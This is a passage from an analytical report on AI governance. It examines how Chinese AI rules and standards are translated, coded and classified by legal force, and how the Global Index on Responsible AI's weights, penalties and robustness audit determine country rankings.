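The China Media Project objected in 2025 that this reads too much into a shared phrase. One of its targets was a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, had described as a sign of "surprising consensus" between the two countries' developers. The China Media Project pointed out that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the standard for generative AI services, so they probably understood "safety" in the way that the standard uses it.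 The case rests on several pieces of evidence:

- Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly, and violations of core socialist values head the list of risks.
- A set of sample questions, partly the work of a body involved in drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity".
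- The China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave no programmes and praised government policy. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but promoted official initiatives too.

Each side has good evidence about a different part of China's system. A laboratory study shows what some Chinese scientists investigate, but not what a regulator demands. The chatbot test shows that political limits reach the finished product, but a test of three models with a handful of questions cannot show whether officials also worry about loss of control.

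In the draft, 29 of the 31 listed risks count as "illegal and unhealthy" information, so it is accurate to describe the standard as mostly content control. The dispute tends to merge this with the claim that the standard is mostly political control, which is harder to establish from the list alone. Only eight of the risks belong to the group on core socialist values, and that group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which worry regulators in many countries. However, the sample questions show how far officials can stretch an item like national unity.

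Convergence is easier to find in research and planning documents than in the rules chatbots must satisfy. The February 2024 version of the requirements mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues report that a later draft dropped it. A database that gives the standard and the roadmap the same "AI safety" code would make them look like one policy. Sheehan's latest proposal, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), depends less on shared definitions. Its goal is "AI safety in parallel", with each country making its own systems safe whether or not the two agree on the same measures.

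### Remedies and what they cost

Coding in the original language prevents a translator's word choice from determining the code, but someone who reads *anquan* still has to choose between two English codes. It also requires fluent coders for every language, and AGORA's team says that it would need more resources and partners to expand beyond mostly English documents. The work is also harder for outsiders to check. Siddiqui and colleagues coded Chinese texts, but their bibliography cites English translations for at least three Chinese sources, including CSET's version of the February 2024 requirements.

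Keeping the source term takes much less work. A record can say "security (*anquan*)" next to the code, as CSET's notes do for the translation as a whole. Users who know the problem can then search for the Chinese word, and others at least get a warning. But a statistical comparison still requires a code, and notes at the front of a translation tend to get lost when someone copies a single clause into a spreadsheet.

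Double translation means coding each disputed clause under both renderings, as in the table above, and flagging the codes that change. A team can then report whether its conclusions hold under both renderings. The method also catches errors that a round-trip check would miss. The amount of extra work depends on how common the term is, and *anquan* appears throughout Chinese AI policy. If Guo and Zhang's windows are representative, more than a third of the passages might need a second look.

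Two bilingual coders working independently would provide the best evidence, because their disagreements would show which terms cause trouble. They would need to know both languages and both legal systems, and few people do. A project that can afford only a few days of their time could have them write a rule with examples for each of a dozen terms, and code a sample of clauses where different translations lead to different codes. Coders who read only English could then apply the rules to the other clauses, provided the translation includes the original Chinese terms.

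## How should Chinese measures, standards and drafts be classified?

China has no single national law on AI, yet a company that launches a public chatbot there has to pass a security assessment, file its algorithm with a regulator and label the images and video it generates. *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes an "extensive AI legislative framework" of algorithm rules, interim measures and labelling rules. Most of these have titles that sound weaker than "act" or "law".

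Databases tend to reduce a document's legal status to a few fields, such as whether it is binding, whether it is an AI law and whether a government has enacted it. Some of the most important Chinese documents can defensibly be coded in more than one way in those fields.

### Who issues what, and what a breach brings

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) ranks Chinese legal documents. Laws, which the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee passes, rank directly below the constitution. Administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, are next, followed by departmental rules from ministries and other central agencies. A departmental rule must implement a higher-ranking document, and it can't restrict people's rights or add to their obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council document.

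Standards, notices and Communist Party documents sit outside this ranking, although many AI requirements appear in them.

| Type | Who issues it | What a breach brings | Example that covers AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Fines, closure or criminal punishment, as the law provides | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI article since January 2026 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Fines and other administrative penalties | 2024 regulations on network data security |
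| Departmental rule | Ministries and central agencies | Penalties from higher laws, or light ones of its own | 2023 interim measures on generative AI |
| Normative document | Any government body, usually by notice | Nothing by itself, but the conduct may also breach a higher rule | 2025 measures on labelling AI content |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | A ban on sale, plus penalties and civil liability | GB 45438-2025, on labelling methods |
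| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards authority | Civil liability, if the company has declared that it follows the standard | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| Party policy | Party bodies | Party discipline | The Central Committee's July 2024 decision on reform |

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, departmental rules can create warnings, public criticism and fines up to a cap, while normative documents can't create any penalty. In lawsuits against the government, courts apply laws and State Council regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules.

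Party policy is the hardest type to fit into a "binding" field because it doesn't bind a chatbot company directly but does direct the people who write the laws. Under the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, the committee reports major legislative questions to the Party leadership and adds projects to carry out the Party's decisions.

A document's title is a poor guide to its type. NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, notes that a few national statutes have "measures", "rules" or "regulations" in their titles. The 2023 generative AI measures and the 2025 labelling measures both have *banfa* (办法, "measures") in their titles, but the 2023 measures are a departmental rule, while the 2025 measures are a normative document because four agencies issued them by notice. The signature is a better guide, since the president signs the order that promulgates a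 law, the premier signs for an administrative regulation, and the head of a department signs for a departmental rule.

The table below gives the most defensible entries for three hard cases.

| Document | Binding? | AI law? | Enacted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 interim measures on generative AI | Yes | Entirely about AI, but not a statute | Yes, in force since 15 August 2023 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Formally no, but largely yes for services that must file | Entirely about AI, but a standard | Issued in April 2025, in effect since 1 November 2025 |
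| Scholars' draft AI law | No | Only a proposal for one | No, and no official body has introduced it |

### "Interim" measures in their fourth year

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued the generative AI measures in July 2023, after a draft that April. The final version has "interim" in its title, as the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) points out. A coder could reasonably take that to mean the measures are a trial or a draft.

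The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are binding and have no end date, despite the word "interim" in their title. In the English translation reproduced in AGORA, Article 24 gives a starting date and no article gives an end date. China's Legislation Law puts a two-year limit on certain stopgap rules by local governments, but not on departmental rules such as these. Breaches bring penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those statutes don't cover a breach, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

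Only some articles of China's generative AI measures impose duties, which is an argument against simply coding the measures as binding. Article 17 requires security assessments and filing, but Article 5 encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content and Article 3 promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. These differences are a reason to code article by article, because a single "non-binding" label would hide the duties.

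Whether the measures count as an "AI law" depends on how the database defines "law". They meet AGORA's test but don't qualify for a count of bills passed into law.

Enactment should be easy to code, and AGORA correctly marks the measures as enacted on 10 July 2023. But it gives the date of proposal as 10 July 2024, presumably a typing error. Using these dates to calculate how quickly China finalises its rules would give minus one year for this document.

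Penalties can also change while the text of the measures stays the same. In January 2026, the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that fails in its cybersecurity duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) where the consequences are grave, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). Because the measures rely on that law for their penalties, some breaches may now carry fines up to 20 times as high. A coder who read the measures in 2023 and did not check again would miss this change.

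### Does a recommended standard bind anyone?

GB/T 45654-2025, the standard with two English titles, one using "security" and the other "safety", is not formally binding. The "T" in its number stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". Under the NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. The law's penalties apply to mandatory standards.

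The argument for the opposite answer rests on the filing system. Article 17 of the interim measures requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms. The article doesn't name a standard. But according to the introduction to GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, the standard mainly targets these same services and supports filing, testing and evaluation.

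The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), had the same role. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published it for providers carrying out safety assessments. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, described it as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

A company that ignores the standard's requirement that 90% of sampled outputs be free of the listed risks doesn't break the Standardization Law. But it has to convince the regulator in some other way that its chatbot is safe, and it can't legally launch until it has filed. Few companies would take that chance, so the standard is probably close to binding for public chatbots.

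The primary sources support nothing stronger than "close to". The standard's statement of scope calls it a "reference" for regulators, and its assessment methods are in an appendix also marked "for reference". Neither the interim measures nor that statement of scope obliges a regulator to reject a service that falls short of the standard. The best evidence would be a record of the filings regulators refused and the clauses the companies failed.

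CSET's introduction to its translation says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. Regulators do act against AI content on a large scale. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. Those totals don't show whether anyone was penalized for missing one of the standard's thresholds.

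A recommended standard can also become binding on a company that declares it follows the standard. Companies must publish a list of the standards they follow, and they are liable under civil law if a product falls short of one on the list. This applies to recommended standards in every industry, so a database that codes "GB/T" standards as purely voluntary will be wrong about any company that has declared one.

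A company that uses a model only internally is outside the interim measures, and a public service with no capacity to influence opinion doesn't have to file. For these companies, GB/T 45654-2025 is advisory. A single "binding" field can't record this, because the answer depends on the company.

The standard's wording doesn't settle whether it is binding. It uses "shall" throughout, as in the rule that providers shall reject a data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy. In technical standards, "shall" marks what a company has to do to claim that it conforms, and it doesn't create a legal duty. A person or a language model that codes by vocabulary would mark the standard as binding. That answer is defensible, but the use of "shall" is a bad reason for it.

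Three Digital Policy Alert entries classify the TC260 standard *Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* differently. One lists it as a "data protection regulation" that "enters into force", another records its adoption as a "cybersecurity regulation", and a third lists it as a "copyright protection regulation". Each label matches something in the standard, and separate entries are useful to someone who follows only copyright. But a count of Chinese "regulations" based on these entries would include one recommended standard three times.

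### Similar cases in Europe and the United States

Some EU standards are voluntary but hard to avoid in practice. One is EN 18031-1, which covers the cybersecurity of internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones and smart-home devices. In January 2025 the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, which made it a "harmonised" standard. A product that meets it is now legally presumed to satisfy the matching requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive. A manufacturer that doesn't apply it must have an outside body assess the product or the company's quality system. The AI Act has the same kind of presumption for high-risk AI systems.

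The practical pressure is similar to that of GB/T 45654-2025, but the EU case is much easier to code because the directive states the legal effect of following the standard and the Official Journal lists any exceptions. For example, the presumption no longer applies if a device lets its user go without a password. In China, a coder has to infer the standard's connection to the law from an introduction, a phrase about "relevant state provisions" and what companies report about filing.

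The American example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It is voluntary for companies, but the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives it legal weight. Under the act, a company that finds its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. A database that records only the framework's own text would miss this legal effect.

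Coding all three documents as "non-binding" would at least treat the countries alike. If coders classify the Chinese standard as binding because of how it works in practice, but the other two as voluntary because of what they are called, the inconsistency would make China look stricter.

### Standards that nobody outside can read

A coder also needs a standard's full text to classify it. In a review of its translations, CSET (2025) found that China's standards body had become less transparent and often waited months to publish the full text of new generative AI safety standards. The regulators issued GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, but the text did not appear on the committee's website until 30 June.

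Two companion standards, one on data annotation and one on training data, took much longer. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 recommends using them alongside it. China finalised both in April 2025, but CSET had still not seen a public full text of either by 19 December.

The delay probably breaks no rule. The Standardization Law requires free public access to mandatory standards but only "promotes" it for recommended ones. The Legislation Law, by contrast, requires timely publication of departmental rules. So the texts most likely to be missing from a database are those whose practical force is hardest to judge.

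In the meantime, coders have only the public drafts to work from. AGORA's entry for the May 2024 draft of GB/T 45654, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, marks it as proposed and not yet enacted, based on a text that staff collected in December 2024. This status is correct for the draft, but a user who took it as the status of the standard would be wrong. Linking each draft to its final version would prevent this mistake.

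Europe has had its own dispute over access, because standards bodies normally sell harmonised standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing four of them.

### A draft law by scholars

The scholars' draft AI law of March 2024 has no official standing. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) gives it ten risk codes and 27 governance codes, all marked as awaiting validation by a second editor. The total of 37 compares with an average of about ten for the documents AGORA had finished coding at its launch. A proposal for a comprehensive law will mention almost everything, so the high count isn't a mistake.

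The interim measures have been in force since 2023, but their AGORA entry has no codes, only a note that coding is in progress. A user who filters AGORA for Chinese documents on a particular risk could therefore find the professors' proposal but miss the measures, which companies have to obey.

AGORA records that the scholars' draft is not enacted and comes from "an authority not tracked by name". But it also labels the draft "proposed", the same label it gives a bill in the US Congress. Unlike the scholars' draft, a bill has a sponsor and a procedure that could turn it into law. The Legislation Law allows the legislature to entrust a draft to outside experts or research institutions, so whether a text by academics is official depends on whether a state body commissioned or introduced it.

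There is still a good argument for keeping the draft in the collection. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who led it, is also listed as a main drafter of GB/T 45654-2025, so the draft's ideas come from people who help write the actual rules. Researchers need this text if they want to know what Chinese experts think an AI law should contain, but the database has to let them exclude it when they want to know what China requires.

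A collection that includes one academic proposal also has to decide whether to include others. Zhejiang University, for example, produced its own proposed AI law in October 2026. If a collection includes only one of these proposals, the most likely reason is that someone happened to translate it.

Most of these problems would go away if databases stopped asking one field to do several jobs. A record could give the document's type and issuer, its formal legal force, and its practical force, with the evidence and the companies affected. Another field could give its stage, with "unofficial proposal" as a separate option from "bill". The practical-force field would be the least reliable, since two coders could weigh the evidence about filing differently. But users could then ignore it, which they can't do when it is mixed into "binding". (How many points an index should award for each type is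 a separate decision.)

### Where Chinese AI legislation stands

According to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025), the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft of a comprehensive AI law for submission to the NPC Standing Committee. The 2025 plan replaced that item with a general phrase about legislative work for the healthy development of AI.

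The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan lists 34 bills for review, none of them an AI law. AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which the committee will review if and when they are ready. In May, the State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). An official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, repeated that aim on 3 November. However, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation", 2026) noted that there was still no unified national law.

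The legislature has nevertheless passed two measures that a search for "artificial intelligence" would find. The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new Article 20, which commits the state to support AI research, computing power and training data, and to encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity. On 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily Online, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

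Neither Article 20 nor the ratification places a duty on AI companies. The new duties came from lower-ranking rules. On 15 July 2026, another set of interim measures took effect, issued by five agencies and covering AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) ("China brings measures on human-like AI interaction into force") reports that providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users addicted. They must also remind users that they are talking to a machine. Customer service bots and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

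## How do scoring rules and weights set a country's rank?

After a researcher labels a document as a law, a guideline or a draft, someone must decide how many points each label earns. These decisions are unusually easy to check in the Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 because Adeleke and colleagues published the formulas, and Adams and colleagues published each country's scores by theme and type of evidence. Anyone can change a rule in a spreadsheet and see which of the 135 countries change rank.

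The index has 38 indicators. Seventeen concern government policy, five concern civil society and 15 come from outside datasets on general conditions. The last is a penalty for harmful government uses of AI.

### What a document is worth

A country can earn up to 22 points on each policy indicator, such as "Children's Rights" or "Impact Assessments". Government initiatives earn 2 points each, up to a total of 6. The other 16 points are for documents, which the index team calls frameworks.

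| Feature of the document | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 |
| Covers the whole economy, not one sector | 1 |
| Consultation with stakeholders | 1 |
| Arrangements for carrying it out, such as an implementing body | 1 |
| Coverage of the indicator's topic | 1 |

A guideline earns 7 points for its type and a draft earns 1. Researchers don't record consultation or implementation arrangements for either, so a guideline can score at most 9 points and a draft at most 3. Any document that exempts defence and security loses 10% of its points.

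The type of document therefore determines three-quarters of the framework score, and its coverage determines one-sixteenth. A law that barely touches the indicator's topic scores higher than a perfect guideline, even though Adeleke and colleagues added several new features to the scoring and describe the 2026 edition as a move beyond merely recording that frameworks exist.

Whether a document is binding affects a country's score much less than the document's type does. Where the points depend on legal force, a binding document gets one point more than a non-binding one (12 against 11, or 11 against 10). An extra point on every policy indicator adds 2.7 points to a country's total. Such a small difference is odd, because one of Adams and colleagues' main findings is that 78% of framework cases in the Global South are non-binding, against 42% in the Global North.

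A mistake about a document's type changes the score far more. If a researcher records a law with full marks as a guideline with full marks, the framework score falls from 16 to 9. The country loses 7/22 of that indicator, or 32 points out of 100. Five of the seven points are lost because of the label, and the other two because researchers skip some questions for guidelines.

Each policy indicator carries 3% or 4% of the total, depending on whether its theme has four indicators or three, so one such mistake lowers a country's total by about one point. The same mistake on all 17 policy indicators, which together carry 60% of the total, would lower it by 60% of 32 points, or about 19 points. That is about the gap between Norway in first place (75.26) and Australia in 23rd (56.40).

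A researcher is unlikely to make the same mistake 17 times, but one document often supports several indicators, so a single mistake can change several scores. For example, if one Chinese law earned full scores on all four policy indicators on trust and safety, and a researcher mistakenly recorded it as a guideline, China would drop from 42nd to 49th.

The emphasis on type has a practical advantage because two researchers will usually agree that an act of parliament is a law, but could easily differ on how well it covers children's rights. The advantage disappears for documents that don't fit the list of types, which runs from international law down to guidelines and drafts and has no entry for technical standards. A researcher recording GB/T 45654-2025, China's recommended standard for chatbots, would presumably call it a guideline and give it 7 points, however closely companies have to follow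 it in practice.

### When a second document lowers the score

Researchers can record up to two frameworks for each indicator, and the index uses the average of their scores. If there is only one, the formula halves its score when it applies only to the state, or only to companies and other non-state bodies. The formula makes no such adjustment when there are two.

The table shows the framework score for a law worth 14 points, alone or with a second document.

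| What the researcher records | If the law has full reach | If the law has partial reach |
|---|---|---|
| The law alone | 14 | 7 |
| The law and a guideline worth 8 | 11 | 11 |
| The law and a draft worth 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the researcher also records a useful guideline, a government with a strong, comprehensive law loses 3 points, while one whose law covers only the state gains 4. Any second document, even a bare draft, raises the score of a government with a partial-reach law, because (14 + x) / 2 is more than 14 / 2, where x is the second document's score.

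Adeleke and colleagues average the two scores because they assume the documents complement each other. That makes sense when one covers ministries and the other covers companies, but the formula doesn't test the assumption, so two documents that both cover only ministries also avoid the halving.

A second document can also add points for initiatives. Researchers can record up to three initiatives for each framework, and the index counts whichever set is larger. If the comprehensive law has no initiatives and the guideline has two, the guideline's initiatives add 4 points, more than the 3 lost to averaging. If the guideline has only one, the country still loses points overall.

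The results therefore depend on when researchers record a second document. The methodology document allows at most two but gives no rule for choosing them, and leaves question-by-question guidance to a separate researchers' handbook. If researchers record every relevant document up to the limit, including a helpful guideline can lower a country's score on an indicator by 14 points out of 100. If they look for a second document only when the first has partial reach, that problem mostly disappears, but the extra search can raise the score by 18 points. A simpler rule would take the better of the two documents and halve its score only if the two together leave out the state or the private sector.

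### EU law in national scores

A researcher with long experience of AI policy debates in Brussels led an assessment of which EU laws count as national frameworks, and the researchers for the EU countries then discussed it as a group. They accepted the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (on online platforms) and the General Data Protection Regulation as binding frameworks in every member state. Together, these three regulations cover ten of the 17 policy indicators.

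Those ten indicators make up 33% of the total score. A member state with no frameworks of its own could get up to 24 points from them (16/22 of 33). The figure is closer to 22 if the researchers deducted points for defence exemptions, as they presumably did because the AI Act excludes military uses. The average country scores only about 35 in total.

The effect is clear in the theme scores. EU law covers all four policy indicators under "Trust and Safety" but none of the three under "AI Use in Public Service".

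| | Trust and Safety | AI Use in Public Service |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring EU member | 68.0 (Romania) | 22.2 (Croatia) |
| Highest-scoring EU member | 83.7 (Netherlands) | 78.1 (France) |

Only two countries outside the EU, Norway and Switzerland, score higher than Romania on trust and safety. On public services, where member states have to rely on their own policies, the gap between the best and the worst is more than three times as wide. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that EU law accounts for much of the strong performance of member states. (They put the number of members in the index at 21, although their country table lists only 20.)

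Counting the AI Act for every EU member is fair if the rank is meant to measure legal protection, because a Romanian job applicant has the same rights under the Act as a Dutch one. But if the rank is meant to measure what each government has done, Romania and the Netherlands should not get equal credit for a law they adopted jointly with 25 other countries. A single score can't measure both, so readers who want to compare governments would do better to look at the public service theme.

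### Why 60, 10 and 30?

The 2026 weights are 60% for government policy, 10% for civil society and 30% for general conditions. They are adapted from the first edition, for which members of the core team each distributed 100 points among the types of evidence. That exercise gave government frameworks and actions 80% and non-state actors 20%. The new structure gives general conditions their own share.

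Adeleke and colleagues chose this split because they assume that government policy is the main driver of responsible AI. They give civil society the least weight because its influence is indirect and the data on it are less comparable between countries. They hope to raise its weight when the data improve.

The weights matter most for countries with very uneven results. For example, China scores higher than South Africa on policy but lower on the other two.

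| | Government policy | Civil society | General conditions | Total with 60/10/30 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50.90 | 33.27 | 48.51 | 43.58 (42nd) | 39.80 (47th) |
| South Africa | 10.81 | 43.73 | 62.72 | 29.68 (77th) | 39.09 (49th) |

Recalculating all the totals with equal weights cuts the gap between China and South Africa from 35 places to two. China barely moves, while South Africa rises 28 places because it has fairly strong institutions but very few documents about AI. China's totals include its penalty.

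Equal weights aren't obviously better, because they would give five civil society indicators as much influence as 17 policy indicators, even though the team trusts the civil society data least. But the comparison shows how much South Africa's rank depends on how a small group of people divided up 100 points.

An indicator's weight also depends on how many others are in its group. Under "Ethics and Sustainability", the general conditions group has two indicators, the rule of law and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, so each carries 3% of the total. "Fairness and Non-Discrimination" also carries 3%. Moving from the lowest low-carbon share in the index to the highest therefore raises a country's score as much as going from zero to a perfect score on fairness in AI. The latter is a generous estimate of what a national version of New York's bias-audit law would bring.

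Adeleke and colleagues considered giving indicators within the same theme different weights. Their statistical checks found that the fairness indicator was somewhat redundant, since its correlation with its theme was 0.93, and that environmental impact could have had more weight. They kept equal weights to make the index simpler and easier to explain.

### Rescaling, gaps and averages

Before averaging the indicators, the team converts them all to a scale from 0 to 100. For policy indicators, 100 means the full 22 points, whether or not any country gets them. For general conditions, the best country in the sample gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Each of the others gets:

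(its value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) × 100

Rescaling values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100 makes a country's score depend on which other countries are in the sample. If raw values run from 20 to 80, a country with a raw value of 50 scores 50. If the lowest-scoring countries drop out and the new minimum is 40, the same country scores 25, although its raw value hasn't changed.

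The two methods also produce scores of different sizes. The average policy indicator scores about 28 out of 100, but several countries with almost no AI policy score above 50 on general conditions. Kosovo, the clearest case, has a policy score of 0 and gets 18.28 of its 18.59 points from general conditions. It ranks 103rd, one place ahead of Tajikistan, which has a policy score of 10.56.

Kosovo also had no data for seven of the 15 general-conditions indicators. The team fills such gaps with older figures from the same source where available, and otherwise usually with the average for countries in the same region and income group. This is sensible and makes little difference to most countries, since each outside dataset covers 96% of them on average. But Kosovo's rank depends almost entirely on general conditions, and nearly half of those values are estimates. When the team counted missing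 values as zero instead, Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine moved by ten places or more.

The index combines scores using the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, so a high score on one type of evidence fully makes up for a low score on another. A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, which favours countries with balanced scores. The team tested a version that adds 50 to each score first, so that a zero doesn't cancel out the other scores, and subtracts 50 at the end. With this version and the 60/10/30 weights, before any penalty, China would score 48.3 instead of 48.4, while South Africa would fall from 29.7 to 26.4.

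Adeleke and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean because responsible AI is a new field in which many countries still have scores of zero. A geometric mean would penalize countries that have started work in only some areas.

### The penalty that decides first place

Researchers looked for credible evidence that a government had used AI in any of seven harmful ways, such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring or discriminatory public services. They found evidence of at least one of these uses in 35 countries. One documented category cuts a country's total by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. The theme scores don't include the penalty, so their average is the country's total before the cut.

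| Country | Cut | Score before | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10% | 77.2 | 69.5 |
| France | 7% | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| Norway | None | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Japan | 4% | 58.0 | 55.7 |
| China | 10% | 48.4 | 43.6 |
| Belarus | 9% | 17.2 | 15.6 |
| Myanmar | 4% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Without any penalties, the Netherlands would rank first, France second and Norway third. China would rise six places to 36th, and the United States would rise one place to 26th.

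The Netherlands also led the 2024 edition, in which the United States came fifth (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024). The American fall to 27th isn't a reliable record of policy changes, because the team rebuilt the index between editions. Adeleke and colleagues don't compare overall scores across them for that reason.

Applying the penalty at the end is meant to make it visible to readers and to keep good results elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse. But a percentage cut takes more points from countries with higher scores. The same 4% cut takes 2.3 points from Japan and half a point from Myanmar. The Netherlands loses about five times as many points as Belarus.

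The penalty also counts categories and ignores severity, so a government responsible for serious violations may still score fairly well, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn of detection bias, since journalists and campaigners can document misuse more easily in open countries. A clean record may therefore mean that a government behaved well or that nobody could report what it did.

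### What the audit varied

In a statistical "pre-audit", Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, using an adapted version of a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Forty-two of these combine one of seven ways of rescaling the indicators with one of three sets of weights (the index's own, equal or random) and one of two kinds of average. The other five rank countries by their positions on the indicators or by comparing countries in pairs.

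The published rank intervals use only the 15 versions with linear rescaling and arithmetic averages. From these, the team dropped each country's highest and lowest rank, leaving 13 ranks per country.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5 to 13 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Malaysia | 54 | 52 to 57 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 55 to 69 |
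| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102 to 131 |

These intervals show that Malaysia's position is much more stable than the United Arab Emirates', although the two countries have the same score. The intervals for the United States and China don't overlap, so the United States stays ahead of China under all the changes that the intervals cover.

The intervals for China and South Africa overlap widely, but this doesn't prove that South Africa is ever ahead, because one change of method can move both countries. With equal weights, China stays narrowly ahead.

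Adeleke and colleagues sometimes call these ranges "confidence intervals", which is misleading. The ranges show only the results from 13 methods the team selected and have no associated probability, whereas a confidence interval describes the uncertainty from a random sample.

They defend the selection by arguing that linear methods fit the index's design and are easier to interpret. Some of the methods they left out are poor alternatives, such as rankings that ignore the index's structure. Geometric averages caused the largest changes, mainly because the survey data contain so many zeros. Still, limiting the test to methods that resemble the index's own will tend to make the index look stable.

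Even with linear methods, about 65% of countries moved ten places or fewer, while some 47 countries, about a third, moved further. Adeleke and colleagues conclude that the index is reliable and statistically coherent, and that the choice of method affects robustness for "a few countries", mostly in the middle of the table. The top and bottom are stable, but "a few" understates how many countries the choice of method affects.

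The audit also kept the penalty in every version, so Norway's interval of 1 to 1 doesn't cover the option of dropping the penalty, which would put Norway third.

Keeping the penalty probably explains China's long interval as well. One of the rescaling methods gives the average country 50 points and most countries fairly close to that. There, a 10% cut leaves any country that scored under 55.6 below the average. On the index's own scale, the same cut leaves China well above the average. Belarus, with a 9% cut, has a similarly long tail. This is an inference, because the methodology document doesn't list each country's rank under each method.

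The team also removed one indicator at a time. Dropping the low-carbon energy share moved ranks the most, by a total of 34 places, followed by cultural and linguistic diversity (30) and access to redress (24).

Those totals look too small if they cover all 135 countries. A country in 50th place that scores 100 on low-carbon energy and 40 on the rule of law would lose 1.8 points without the energy indicator. If other countries' scores stayed the same, it would fall to 56th. A handful of such drops would add up to 34 places, so the figure may count only some of the shifts.

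Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent, but Adams and colleagues thank one of the methodology's co-authors for the "statistical review of the Index". If that review was the audit, it was a careful internal check.

### What the audit left alone

All 47 versions start from the same codes. If a researcher recorded a guideline as a law, missed a programme or credited a workshop unrelated to AI, the mistake is in every version and doesn't widen the interval. The intervals therefore show how much a rank depends on the formula, but not how much it depends on the researcher's coding.

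Coding differences can matter more. Indonesia ranks 53rd with 38.83 points, and its published interval runs from 47 to 56. Suppose a more persistent researcher had found one more government initiative for each policy indicator. Each initiative would add 2 of the 22 points on its indicator, or 9.1 points out of 100, and Indonesia's total would rise by 5.5. Indonesia would then rank 41st, well outside its interval, with no change in its policies or the formula.

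A country's only researcher, if strict or pressed for time, will tend to lower all 17 scores together. If the errors were random, many would cancel out, because a researcher who missed a programme on one indicator might be generous on another.

Adding coding error to the intervals wouldn't require a new index. If second researchers independently coded a sample, the team would know how often the codes differ and by how much. A program could then change the codes at random to match those differences, recalculate the ranking, repeat both steps thousands of times and report the range that contains, say, 90% of each country's ranks. It should apply a researcher's strictness to all of a country's indicators together, since averaging over indicators doesn't remove that error. The team already publishes its survey data and scoring script, so it would need only the second set of codes.

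## Why do different indexes rank the same country differently?

Within one index, a change of weights or a strict researcher can move a country by ten or twenty places. The gaps between indexes are often wider. China ranks 8th in the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights and 42nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI, and this gap could exist even if neither team made a mistake.

### Five countries in three indexes

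The table shows the latest editions. The governance column comes from sorting the pillar scores that Iida and colleagues published for Oxford Insights. The tiers come from a May talk by Rotenberg (2026), founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*. Rotenberg named only some of the 90 countries, and South Africa was not among them.

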